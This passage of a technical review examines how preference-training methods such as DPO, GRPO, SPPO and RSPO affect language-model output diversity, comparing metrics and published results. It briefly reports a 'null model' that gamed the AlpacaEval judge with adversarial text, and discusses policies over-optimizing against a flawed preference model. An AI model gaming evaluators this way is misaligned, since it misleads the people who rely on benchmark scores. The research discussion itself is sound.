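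Jain and colleagues argue that no single notion of diversity suits all prompts. Two solutions to an algebra problem should reach the same answer but may use different methods, while two stories should differ in more than vocabulary. They divide prompts into eight categories, define what counts as a meaningful difference in each, and give that definition to the judge model. They call the result functional diversity.

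To validate it, they recruited 22 annotators, half of whom labeled 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or different without seeing the category definitions. The majority labels had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the three judge models they tested, 0.78 with embedding distance and 0.63 with vocabulary diversity. An existing classifier that applies one definition of meaningful difference to every prompt reached only 0.60.

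The advantage was much less clear for creative writing, where the judges' correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 and embedding distance reached 0.79. The annotators also agreed least on these prompts. Two thirds of the pairs came from instructions that asked GPT-4o for the same kind of difference the judges were looking for, which may have made the differences easy to spot.

Jain and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with online DPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces responses that score above their group's average, using the same reward model for both. The training prompts came from either WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, or UltraFeedback. The table shows the average number of functionally different responses among five samples at temperature 1, as judged by GPT-4o.

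| Task | What counts as different | Before training | GRPO, WildChat | GRPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | Answer | 1.45 | 4.00 | 3.94 |
| Question with several correct answers | Answer | 2.31 | 2.69 | 2.75 |
| Random choice | Option chosen | 3.71 | 3.93 | 4.29 |
| Problem with one solution | Method | 2.42 | 3.09 | 2.67 |
| Practical problem with many solutions | Solution or method | 2.68 | 1.16 | 1.50 |
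| Information about the world | Factual perspective | 2.00 | 1.04 | 1.83 |
| Creative writing | Plot, tone or similar | 2.51 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| Advice or opinions | Viewpoint | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.51 |

They conclude that functional diversity does not necessarily collapse after preference training and sometimes increases. An earlier study had found that token entropy falls. Both results are possible under the entropy formula above, because a model can use fewer wordings and still express the same ideas.

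The GRPO results offer only limited support for this conclusion. With WildChat prompts, functional diversity fell in all four open-ended categories, and information requests ended up with close to one perspective each. It increased most on questions with a single correct answer. Four different answers to one of these questions include at least three wrong ones, so this increase is a loss of reliability. Jain and colleagues exclude this category from their overall averages.

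DPO increased diversity with one set of training prompts and reduced it with another. With WildChat prompts and a weak penalty (β = 0.01), the number of functionally different responses rose in all four open-ended categories, including from 2.5 to 3.3 in creative writing. With UltraFeedback prompts and the same penalty, the number fell to about one on both kinds of problem-solving task. A comparison between DPO and a Nash-seeking method could therefore favor either one depending on the training prompts, even with the same metric.

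### Whether the choice of metric can decide the verdict

Researchers often choose a diversity metric because it is conventional or easy to compute. For RSPO, Tang and colleagues reported self-BLEU, which needs no judge model and no access to probabilities. Researchers who report several metrics sometimes find that the metrics give conflicting results for the same responses.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for choosing unlikely tokens when a small network predicts the resulting text badly. The paper compares this method with ordinary RLHF and with a version that directly rewards low self-BLEU and low embedding similarity. The table shows the results for Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, with ten responses per prompt. Higher values mean more diversity for distinct-n and EAD, and less diversity for the other two metrics.

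| Training | Distinct-n | EAD | Self-BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.186 | 0.735 | 0.290 | 0.677 |
| RLHF | 0.169 | 0.650 | 0.310 | 0.767 |
| RLHF with diversity rewards | 0.160 | 0.680 | 0.348 | 0.746 |
| Curiosity-driven RLHF | 0.190 | 0.742 | 0.286 | 0.731 |

The curiosity-driven model is slightly more diverse than the supervised one on all three lexical metrics, but clearly less diverse on embedding similarity. The method would appear to recover all the variety RLHF removes if a paper reported only self-BLEU, but only about 40% if it reported only embedding similarity. This pattern makes sense because the method rewards unlikely tokens, which change wording more directly than meaning.

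The model with diversity rewards is less diverse than ordinary RLHF on distinct-n and self-BLEU, but more diverse on embedding similarity and on EAD, another version of distinct-n. The size of an improvement also depends on the metric. Sun and colleagues report that on Reddit summaries, their method improved diversity over RLHF by 33% as measured by distinct-n but by only 4% as measured by embedding similarity.

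Diversity scores are least reliable when the same metric serves as both training reward and test. Jain and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO that multiplies each response's reward by its diversity. When GPT-4o judged diversity during training on WildChat prompts, the number of functionally different creative responses rose to 4.36 out of five, compared with 3.53 when a separate classifier judged it. But GPT-4o also judged the final responses, so some of the gap may come from the model learning GPT-4o's criteria for difference. Testing this would require a different judge or human readers.

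## What the experiments found

Only one paper on Nash-seeking training appears to report a measurement of output diversity. Tang and colleagues compared RSPO, which adds a penalty to self-play, with SPPO, which has none, and found less repetition in the penalized models. They did not run the same test on a reward-based method. No experiment seems to have compared the per-prompt diversity of a Nash-seeking method with that of PPO or DPO.

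### Which papers measured diversity

The table below covers the methods from the earlier sections and three more. IPO-MD, from Calandriello and colleagues, trains online IPO on samples from a blend of the current and reference policies, which Nash-MD also samples from. ONPO, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, predicts that each response will keep its win rate from the previous round and takes an extra step based on that prediction. MNPO, from Wu, Huang and colleagues' *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, has each policy compete against a population of opponents instead of one.

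| Method | Claim about output diversity | Diversity metric | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF (Nash-MD) | Only that it fits diverse preferences | None | Pairwise preferences among 14 summarization models |
| IPO-MD | None known | None known | Pairwise preferences |
| SPPO | None known | None known | Benchmark scores against iterative DPO and IPO |
| DNO | None known | None known | Win rates |
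| INPO | None known | None known | Win rates |
| MPO | None known | None known | Win rates |
| EGPO | None known | None known | Win rates |
| ONPO | None | None | Benchmark scores against iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO |
| MNPO | Only that it covers diverse preferences | None known | Benchmark scores against earlier Nash-seeking methods |
| S-SPPO | Output keeps its variety | None | Benchmark scores against SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO |
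| RSPO | More varied than SPPO | Self-BLEU, against SPPO only | Benchmark scores against SPPO, iterative DPO and others |

"None known" is a weaker finding than "none", because an appendix could still contain a remark or a measurement.

The claims for NLHF and MNPO are about variety in people's preferences. Wu and colleagues report that MNPO does better than earlier methods when annotators differ from one another, but a model could achieve this with a single answer that most annotators accept. The claim for S-SPPO is about variety in the model's output. Chen and colleagues credit part of its improvement to "latent diversity", which comes from the loss term that pushes internal representations apart. Adding only this term to SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.8% to 45.2%, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but that gain is not evidence that the responses became more varied.

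Several of these papers included models that would have allowed a direct comparison. Munos and colleagues started from one supervised summarization model and trained one RLHF baseline and 12 models that learned from a preference model, each for 10,000 steps. They then used PaLM 2 Large to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for every pair of models, for a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. Only two of the 12 models beat the RLHF baseline by more than that margin. Both used Nash-MD-PG. The one with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy won 60% of comparisons with the baseline, and the one with a weight of 0.375 won 56%.

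Even these results do not show which approach is better. The RLHF baseline learned from a reward model that agreed with human raters about 76% of the time at its peak, while the other models learned from a preference model that reached about 78%. Munos and colleagues say that this makes a fair comparison difficult and that they did not aim to show that one method was superior. They also did not test their argument about diversity, which would have required sampling several summaries of the same post from each model and measuring how much those summaries differed.

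The ONPO experiments come closer to a direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 with four methods, using the same prompts and number of rounds for each. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 32.0% for iterative DPO, 33.1% for SPPO, 35.3% for INPO and 42.8% for ONPO. They ran a similar comparison on a Llama 3 8B model. But they evaluated only the quality of answers, and they gave no error bars, citing the cost of repeating such experiments.

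They also argue that ONPO needs no explicit penalty because its updates already keep the policy close to the starting model. If so, that closeness could preserve diversity whether or not training reached a mixed equilibrium. But they report neither the final KL from the starting model nor the diversity of the outputs, so readers can't check whether the policy stayed close or whether its outputs stayed diverse.

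The S-SPPO paper isolates the effect of the objective even more tightly by comparing SPPO with iterative DPO and iterative IPO, using the same procedure for generating responses and training on them and changing only the loss. On Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, the third-round length-controlled win rates were 22.3% for DPO, 20.1% for IPO and 28.5% for SPPO. The comparison did not include a diversity score, so it doesn't show whether SPPO's objective preserved more variety than DPO's in this setting.

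### RSPO against SPPO

RSPO adds its penalty to SPPO's squared-error loss:

RSPO loss = SPPO loss + λ · R(π, μ)

R is a measure of the difference between the two policies, and λ sets its weight. Tang and colleagues tried several measures. Reverse KL, or KL(π ‖ μ), is the usual KL penalty, and it is large when the policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Forward KL, or KL(μ ‖ π), is large when the policy drops responses that the reference policy often produces. The χ² divergence is based on squared differences, so it grows faster than reverse KL when the policy makes a response much more likely than it was under μ:

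χ² = ½ Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y) − 1)²

For the diversity experiment, Tang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 in three rounds, each on a different third of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with PairRM as the judge, as in SPPO. To measure diversity, they generated 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, kept the first 200 tokens of each response and calculated self-BLEU, where a lower score means the responses share less wording.

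| Penalty | Weight | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length-controlled win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 0 | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.758 | 28.53% |
| χ² | 0.1 | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.739 | 29.97% |
| Forward and reverse KL | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.714 | 35.44% |
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 34.21% |

SPPO's self-BLEU barely changed, while all three penalized versions became less repetitive. Reverse KL had the largest effect. Its advantage over SPPO grew from 0.004 after the first round to 0.024 after the second and 0.067 after the third.

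The reverse-KL model's extra variety does not seem to come from worse answers. It had a higher win rate than SPPO and almost the same score on the reward model ArmoRM (0.718 against 0.716).

Tang and colleagues also give a toy example in which a policy chooses points on a plane. Some areas earn a high reward, and the reference policy chooses every point with equal probability. SPPO's samples gathered at a single point in the high-reward areas, while RSPO's stayed spread over several parts of them. They show this result in plots, without a diversity score.

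Tang and colleagues present the example as a case with several equally good responses. If those responses tie, a policy that always picks one of them is still a Nash policy, so SPPO's collapse doesn't mean it missed the equilibrium.

The uniform reference policy also makes the example unusually favorable to RSPO. The main text describes the penalty as an entropy term, while the appendix describes it as forward KL to the uniform policy. Either one directly rewards spreading probability evenly. A language model's reference policy is far from uniform, so penalizing departures from it does not reward variety in general.

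### Gaps in the comparison

The abstract lists response diversity among the areas where RSPO is consistently superior. Tang and colleagues measured diversity on one base model and against one competing method. They also trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B with RSPO, but reported only win rates and response lengths for those models.

The most serious gap is the lack of a diversity score for any reward-based method. The same paper compares RSPO's win rates with those of SimPO, a reward-based method that needs no reference policy, and Snorkel, a public Mistral model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO. Snorkel started from the same Mistral model as RSPO and also used PairRM, so its self-BLEU would have been a useful comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether RSPO's outputs are more varied than DPO's, less varied, or about the same.

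There is also no score for Mistral before training, so it is unclear whether SPPO reduced variety at all. A self-BLEU of 0.758 could be close to the untrained model's score or well above it.

Even the comparison with SPPO may mix different training runs. The win rates listed beside SPPO's self-BLEU scores (24.79%, 26.89% and 28.53%) come from the original SPPO paper. When Tang and colleagues trained SPPO themselves, they got 26.36%, 28.38% and 29.17%. The diversity scores probably come from the released SPPO models, since their paper used one of these for another benchmark. If so, some of the difference in diversity could reflect training differences other than the penalty.

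Tang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars and do not state the sampling temperature. Random variation in the sampled responses probably can't explain the main result, a self-BLEU gap of 0.067. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so even if self-BLEU had a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts, the standard error of its average would be only about 0.005. SPPO's rise of 0.007 is not much larger than that. This calculation accounts only for sampling from a finished model. Retraining with a different random seed could also change the score, and nobody has measured by how much.

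Tang and colleagues also reported diversity at only one weight for each penalty, although they varied the weights to study win rate and response length. If the penalty causes the variety, self-BLEU should change consistently as the penalty's weight increases. The chosen weights also make it hard to compare the types of penalty. Reverse KL at 0.5 preserved more variety than χ² at 0.1, but a different pair of weights might have reversed the order.

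According to the caption of the diversity results, every penalty except forward KL improved diversity. But forward KL appears in those results only in combination with reverse KL, and that combination produced more varied outputs than SPPO.

Self-BLEU also measures only wording. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training reduced semantic diversity in the Olmo 3 models, while EAD, another word-based metric, stayed stable or rose. RSPO's lower self-BLEU could therefore come with higher, unchanged or lower semantic diversity.

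Cutting responses to 200 tokens keeps differences in length from affecting the score, but it leaves out most of the text. After three rounds, responses averaged 2,163 characters for SPPO and 2,286 for the model with both KL penalties. At four to five characters per token, the test covered about two fifths of a typical response, so RSPO may have made only the openings more varied.

### Why reverse KL might raise diversity

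Researchers usually associate reverse KL with less variety. If μ produces A and B each half the time, a policy that always produces A has a reverse KL of only log 2, or about 0.69, but an infinite forward KL because it never produces B. A reverse-KL penalty therefore only mildly discourages a policy from dropping one of two common answers.

Tang and colleagues suggest that reverse KL can still raise diversity when μ often produces several kinds of response, because pulling the policy toward μ would bring some of them back. This is plausible and agrees with the exact solution of the penalized game, in which equally good responses keep the proportions they had under μ. But the explanation depends on how varied μ was, which has not been measured.

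The same paper attributes the higher win rates under reverse KL to its "mode-seeking behavior", meaning that it concentrates the policy on the responses that μ produces most. The two explanations could both be true if μ has several common kinds of good response and the policy concentrates on all of them. They are still in tension, because mode-seeking is the usual reason to expect reverse KL to reduce diversity.

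Adding forward KL to reverse KL gave a less varied model (0.714 against 0.691), although forward KL should in principle protect variety better. Tang and colleagues attribute this to how they estimated forward KL. They sampled responses from the current policy, weighted each by μ(y)/π(y), and clipped large values at 10 to keep training stable. A response that μ often produces and the policy has almost stopped producing would get a very large weight, but it seldom appears in the samples, and clipping limits its influence when it does. The estimate is therefore weakest for the responses that forward KL is supposed to protect. The paper also describes a version that avoids this problem by sampling from μ directly, but reports no diversity score for it.

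The penalty may also work simply by restraining SPPO's very large updates. Tang and colleagues estimate reverse KL by squaring log[π(y)/μ(y)] for each sampled response. In the first round, the current policy is still μ, so the SPPO loss and the penalty both depend on this log-ratio. If a is the log-ratio and c is SPPO's target for it, then

(a − c)² + λa² = (1 + λ) · (a − c/(1 + λ))² + constant

With λ = 0.5, the first round of RSPO is the same as SPPO with every target cut by a third and the loss multiplied by 1.5, so this round introduces no new property of the equilibrium.

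In later rounds, SPPO's target is relative to the latest policy, while the penalty is still relative to μ. If the latest policy has a log-ratio of b relative to μ, the next log-ratio would be b + c under SPPO and (b + c)/(1 + λ) under RSPO. With the same target c in each round, the log-ratio after three rounds would be 3c under SPPO and 1.41c under RSPO. This could explain why the difference in self-BLEU grew from round to round.

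Real training falls well short of these targets. RSPO appears to keep SPPO's step size of 1,000. If a response with a target log-ratio of 100 has reached a log-ratio of 10 during the first round, the penalty weakens the remaining push toward the target by only about 6%. The penalty's effect grows as the policy moves away from μ, which again fits a small difference in the first round and a larger one later.

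The same step size makes it unlikely that RSPO's variety comes from reaching the equilibrium of the penalized game. That equilibrium depends on the penalty's weight divided by the step size, which is 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005. With a penalty this weak, the equilibrium policy would almost never produce an answer that 80% of people reject in favor of another. If the trained model does produce such answers, it would have to be because training stopped long before the equilibrium.

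It is unclear whether RSPO stayed closer to its starting point than SPPO did. The RSPO model with both KL penalties wrote longer responses than the SPPO model and had a higher win rate, so by these measures it had changed more from the original Mistral. Tang and colleagues do not report either finished model's KL divergence from μ.

The change in scores over training is also hard to interpret without the untrained model's score. The reverse-KL version scored 0.747 after one round and 0.691 after three. If the original Mistral scored 0.69 or lower, the first round removed variety and the penalty later restored some of it. If Mistral scored about 0.75, training made the model more varied than the reference policy. A pull toward μ would not by itself explain that, but the preference game might, because an equilibrium can favor responses that μ underproduces.

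Another possible explanation involves the arbitrary preferences between near-identical responses that Chen and colleagues documented in PairRM. RSPO's penalty counteracts any change in probability, so it could undo many of the changes these preferences cause. The model would then keep more phrasings of the same answer and score as more diverse on self-BLEU.

None of these explanations requires a game. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work on f-DPO, which replaces the reverse-KL penalty in DPO with other divergences and mainly demonstrated gains in diversity. The choice of penalty can therefore affect diversity in a reward-based method too. RSPO's results are better evidence that penalties preserve diversity than that equilibria do, because RSPO and SPPO train on the same preference game and differ in the penalty.

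### Diversity after PPO and DPO

Experiments on reward-based methods provide some context, but their results conflict. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that a summarization model trained with PPO had far less per-prompt diversity than its supervised counterpart. *AdvisorQA* (2024), which tested models that answer requests for advice, reports more diversity in its PPO models than in its supervised and DPO models. Both PPO models had a self-BLEU of 0.40, while the others scored between 0.41 and 0.47 (lower scores mean more diversity).

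*AdvisorQA* attributes the difference to the way DPO directly raises the probability of the winning answers in its dataset. The DPO models did overlap more with the dataset's reference answers, with largest overlap scores of 0.30 and 0.27, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for the other models. PPO learns from the model's own responses, so it pushes the model less toward the dataset's wording. But the PPO models were less safe than the DPO models, so some of their extra variety may have come from answers a developer would not want.

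This contrast matters for Nash-seeking methods because most of them also train on the model's own responses. If such a method produced more varied outputs than ordinary DPO, the source of the training responses could explain the difference. Iterative DPO is the better comparison because it also samples new responses in each round.

*Back to Basics* (2024) compares PPO and DPO with simpler reinforcement-learning methods, using Llama-based models and a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. The DPO model's responses averaged 104 tokens and the PPO model's only 16. Because the lengths differ so much, word-based diversity scores are weak evidence about the effects of the training objectives.

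The simpler methods in *Back to Basics* give better evidence on whether higher reward must reduce diversity. One of them, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. It achieved higher rewards than the alternatives, with a similar score for single-word variety. Scores for two-word sequences tended to fall slightly as reward increased. At least on these metrics, higher reward did not come with a large loss of diversity.

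DPO's effect on diversity also depends on the model's earlier training and on the training prompts, so there is no single DPO baseline against which to compare Nash-seeking methods. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks in the Olmo 3 models trained to reason step by step, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the general instruction-following models. They suggest that DPO can partly correct a distribution that supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed. Jain and colleagues found that DPO could raise or lower the number of different answers, depending on the training prompts.

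### Why scores from different papers can't be combined

There is no direct comparison of RSPO with PPO and DPO, and three papers that report self-BLEU show why RSPO's scores can't be compared with published scores for the other two methods.

| Source | Responses | Lowest self-BLEU | Highest self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Ten per UltraFeedback prompt | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| *AdvisorQA* | Advice from the same model | 0.40 | 0.47 |
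| Tang and colleagues | 16 per AlpacaEval prompt, first 200 tokens | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Methods within any one of these papers differ by at most about 0.07, but the most repetitive model in *AdvisorQA* scores 0.22 lower than the most varied model in the RSPO experiment. The choice of test could account for the whole gap between SPPO's 0.758 and the PPO models' 0.40, so those scores don't show that SPPO is more repetitive.

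Self-BLEU depends on the prompts as well as on the number of responses, truncation and temperature. Prompts that call for a fixed format or a short factual answer lead to more repetition than open questions. The score also depends on the length of the word sequences compared and the rules for splitting text into words.

The scores may not measure the same kind of diversity. *AdvisorQA* describes self-BLEU as the similarity among pieces of advice from the same language model, which could mean repeated answers to one question or answers pooled across different questions. Pooling across questions would measure across-prompt diversity and would normally lower the overlap.

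Comparing methods only within each paper avoids some of these problems, but it does not produce a ranking. RSPO's outputs were more varied than SPPO's on AlpacaEval prompts, and PPO's were less varied than those of supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, but these two results can't be linked because they have no model in common. Even if the untrained Mistral model linked them, a ranking would require PPO to affect diversity similarly on both tasks, and the *AdvisorQA* results show that the direction of its effect can change.

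## How diversity trades off against win rate

RSPO's reverse-KL model beat SPPO on both win rate and self-BLEU, so quality and diversity can improve together. But the higher diversity did not cause the higher win rate. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval don't reward a model for having several good answers to a prompt, and developers sometimes measure win rate with settings that remove nearly all randomness. Researchers need a curve of quality against diversity for each method to measure the trade-off, because a single pair of scores can be misleading.

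### A fixed opponent can't reward mixing

Suppose a benchmark compares a model's response to each prompt with a response from a fixed opponent. Let w(y) be the probability that the judge prefers response y to the opponent's. The model's expected win rate on that prompt is

W(π) = Σ π(y) · w(y)

A policy's win rate is the average of its responses' individual win rates, w(y), weighted by how often it produces each response. This average can't exceed the highest w(y), so a policy that always gives the response with the highest w(y) does at least as well as any mixture. This follows because the preference payoff is linear in each player's policy, a property that Tang and colleagues state and use to prove that exact RSPO updates converge.

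Mixing actions improves a policy's win rate against an opponent who knows the policy and chooses the best reply to it. The table gives win rates in rock-paper-scissors, counting a tie as half a win.

| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always paper | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Half rock, a quarter each of paper and scissors | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
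| Even mixture (Nash) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the benchmark's opponent always played rock, a model that always played paper would score 100% and the Nash policy would score 50%. An opponent that switched to scissors would beat the paper-only model every time, but no opponent could reduce the Nash policy's score below 50%. A leaderboard with a fixed opponent would therefore rank the Nash policy below a model that is easy to exploit.

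AlpacaEval 2.0 has this design. Its score is corrected for length, so it is not a simple average of win rates, but the correction does not reward variety. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out more generally that a model can often maximize accuracy and win rate by always giving the same high-quality response to a given prompt. Tsai and colleagues cite an extreme case, a "null model" that returned the same adversarially written text for every prompt and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The text exploited a weakness in the judge, but the model's complete lack of variety did not lower its score.

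Rankings can also depend on which opponent the benchmark uses. In Tsai and colleagues' tests of their Llama models, the first round of practical DNO had a higher length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o than DPO on a fixed dataset did (39.0% vs. 37.0%), but a lower one against the older GPT-4-0613 (61.4% vs. 66.4%). These are single training runs, and such a reversal doesn't require cyclic preferences, but it means that performance against one fixed opponent is a poor guide to worst-case performance.

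Win rates against several opponents are a better guide than a win rate against one. With PairRM as judge, Tang and colleagues' RSPO model with both KL penalties won 57% of comparisons with SPPO, 55% with the iterative DPO model Snorkel and 50% with SimPO. A Nash policy under PairRM's preferences would also score at least 50% against each of the three. But nobody had trained those opponents to beat RSPO, so a harder test would be to freeze the RSPO model and train a new opponent against it.

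The win-rate formula also limits how much mixing answers can lower the win rate. If two answers beat the opponent 40% and 38% of the time, an even mixture wins 39% of the time, one point less than always giving the better answer. If their win rates are equal, mixing them doesn't lower the win rate at all. A large loss of win rate therefore means that the extra variety includes clearly worse answers.

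A benchmark can reward mixing if it scores several responses together. Suppose 60% of users want answer A and 40% want answer B. If each user sees one response, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of users, and one that picks A or B with equal probability satisfies 50%. If each user sees five responses and needs only one to be the answer they want, the first model still satisfies 60%, but the second satisfies 97%.

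In SPPO's original evaluation, choosing the response with the highest PairRM score out of 16 added about 3.6 points to the length-controlled win rate of both SPPO and Snorkel, which was trained with iterative DPO. It added 5.3 points for the Mistral model they both started from. By this measure, SPPO kept no more useful variation than iterative DPO, and both kept less than the original model had. The evidence is weak because the gain depends on differences in quality that PairRM can detect. A model could offer many different ideas of equal quality and gain nothing.

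### Win rate and diversity at different temperatures

Tsai and colleagues generated the responses for their win-rate tests at a temperature of 0.001, which makes the model practically deterministic. A token that leads another by 51% to 49% becomes about 10^17 times as likely to be chosen. If training had produced a policy that mixed three answers evenly, the tests would have included only one of them, and the Nash guarantee would not apply to the policy being tested.

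The response a model gives near temperature zero need not be its most common one at temperature 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model begins 60% of its responses with "You", followed by one of three equally likely suggestions, and 40% with "Take", always followed by the same suggestion. Near temperature zero it begins with "You", so it gives a response that had a probability of only 20%, although the "Take" response had 40%.

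Diversity tests need a higher temperature, because near temperature zero the samples would all be the same. A paper that measures win rate at one temperature and diversity at another is therefore describing two different policies. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one good answer 60% of the time and various poor ones otherwise. If the good answer beats the opponent in 50% of comparisons and the poor ones in 20%, the model's win rate is 38%. If the model gives only the good answer near temperature zero, its win rate there is 50%. Reporting that 50% alongside the diversity at temperature 1 would make the model look both good and varied, although no single temperature provides both.

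The known settings for the main Nash-seeking experiments are as follows.

| Experiment | Training responses | Responses for win rate | Responses for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Temperature 1, all tokens allowed | None known | No test |
| DNO, original | Temperature 0.7, top 95% of probability | None known | No test |
| DNO, Tsai and colleagues | Temperature 0.7, top 95% of probability | Temperature 0.001 | No test |
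| RSPO | None stated | None stated | None stated |

RSPO's diversity samples can't have been generated at temperature zero, because repeated responses to a prompt would then be identical and have a self-BLEU of 1, well above the reported scores. The win rates could have been measured at any temperature, so it is unclear whether the same output distribution has both the higher win rate and the greater diversity.

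The temperature during training also matters, because it determines which answers the annotator can rate. Suppose a single token decides between two answers, and the model gives the second one 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, that share falls to about 4%. The first answer then has about 96% of the probability, so a rule that keeps only the top 95% discards the second. With DNO's settings, the annotator would never see the second answer among the model's samples, even if people preferred it. The same happens to any answer with a probability below about 11% in such a two-way choice. SPPO's settings leave the probabilities unchanged, so five samples would include the 10% answer 41% of the time.

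### SPPO over nine rounds

Tang and colleagues repeated SPPO's three-round experiment on Mistral 7B with the default settings and extended it to nine rounds. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates and average response lengths in characters for selected rounds.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 |
| 1 | 26.36% | 24.04% | 1,802 |
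| 3 | 29.17% | 29.75% | 2,051 |
| 6 | 28.03% | 30.99% | 2,435 |
| 8 | 22.94% | 28.26% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47% | 28.57% | 3,402 |

The length-controlled win rate peaked in round three and then fell 4.7 points by round nine, losing about two fifths of its improvement over the untrained model. The raw win rate fell only 1.2 points over the same rounds, which is less than its standard error of about 1.6. Responses became 66% longer, so most of the fall in the length-controlled win rate reflects a larger correction for length rather than many more lost comparisons.

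Tang and colleagues suggest that the cause is over-optimization, in which the policy learns to produce responses that the preference model overrates. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters, so it may make many such errors. This is a hypothesis, and reused prompts are another possible cause, because nine rounds can't all use fresh ones.

Their illustration of over-optimization is a game in which each player picks a number. The true equilibrium is (−0.2, 0.6), but a small error in the payoff moves it to (0, 1). Training without a penalty moves toward the wrong equilibrium, while a well-tuned penalty for straying from a reference point stops it closer to the true one. The example favors the penalty because the reference point and the wrong equilibrium are on opposite sides of the true one, so pulling training toward the reference also pulls it toward the true equilibrium.

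The results with a larger preference model fit the hypothesis better. With PairRM, the reverse-KL penalty raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B from 38.77% to 43.66%. With GPM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter preference model, the paper gives an improvement of only 0.44 points, which appears to be RSPO's lead over SPPO. If so, the penalty helped much less with the better preference model, as expected if it mainly protects against the preference model's errors.

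Over-optimization could reduce both quality and variety. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, and prefer each of them to a padded answer D 70% of the time. The true Nash policy mixes A, B and C equally. But if PairRM mistakenly gives D a 60% chance of beating each of them, D becomes a Condorcet winner and the Nash policy under PairRM always gives D. That policy has no variety, and people prefer it to the true Nash policy only 30% of the time.

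Diversity and win rate would not necessarily fall at the same time. Suppose D starts with a probability of 4% and A, B and C start with 32% each.

| Probability of D | Win rate against the true Nash policy, as judged by people | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 49% | 69% |
| 25% | 45% | 75% |
| 90% | 32% | 19% |

Diversity rises at first, because D is one more kind of answer, and falls once most answers are D. A higher diversity score early in training could therefore be a sign that over-optimization has begun.

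Tang and colleagues give no diversity score for rounds four to nine, so it is unknown whether diversity fell along with the length-controlled win rate. Repeating their self-BLEU test on the later checkpoints would take little compute, but its 200-token limit would cover only about a quarter of an average round-nine response.

### Drawing the frontier

A quality-diversity frontier gives the best quality available at each level of diversity. In a simple case it can be calculated exactly. Suppose three responses beat the opponent 50%, 48% and 30% of the time. For a given entropy, the policy with the highest win rate has the form

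π(y) ∝ exp(w(y)/c)

where a larger c gives more weight to variety.

| c | Win rate | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (always the best response) | 50.0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 49.5% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 49.0% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 47.8% | 56% |
| Very large (all equally likely) | 42.7% | 67% |

Gaining the first 49 points of variety lowers the win rate by one point, because it only requires using the second response, which is nearly as good as the first. Gaining the next 18 lowers it by more than six points, because that requires using the third response. Results from the same method with different values of c can therefore look like results from two methods, one more accurate and one more creative.

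*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) reports that raising a trained model's sampling temperature usually increases diversity and lowers quality. It also finds that alignment training concentrates probability sharply early in a response. The same temperature may therefore add less variety to one model than to another, which is a reason to compare models across a range of temperatures rather than at just one.

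Yang's own method, BACO, combines an aligned model with the base model it was trained from. A router chooses between the two models for each token, and changing the router's threshold moves the system along the curve. Yang compares methods by Coverage, which reflects how much of the high-quality, high-diversity region a method's curve covers, and Dominance, which reflects how much of the combined frontier the method contributes. When quality was measured by a reward score and diversity by the entropy of meanings, BACO had higher Coverage than the baselines and contributed most of the frontier. BACO requires only two existing models, so a method that needs new training should at least beat it.

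DivPO instead changes how training pairs are chosen. Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. The preferred response in each pair is the most unusual one near the top of the reward range, and the rejected response is the most typical one near the bottom. A threshold ρ sets how far from the top or bottom these responses may be. At ρ = 0, the pairs are the same as in ordinary DPO with the best and worst responses, so varying ρ is another way to trace a curve of diversity against win rate.

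Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before further training, the model chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time, and raising its temperature sharply reduced quality. Online DivPO increased diversity, the share of distinct attributes among valid outputs, by up to 45.6% over online DPO, with better quality. Both scores came from the same 10,000 outputs at temperature 1, so diversity and quality were measured under the same settings. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DivPO was more diverse than every baseline at any fixed quality target. Such a result would support Nash-seeking methods if one of them had produced it, but DivPO uses a reward model and the DPO loss.

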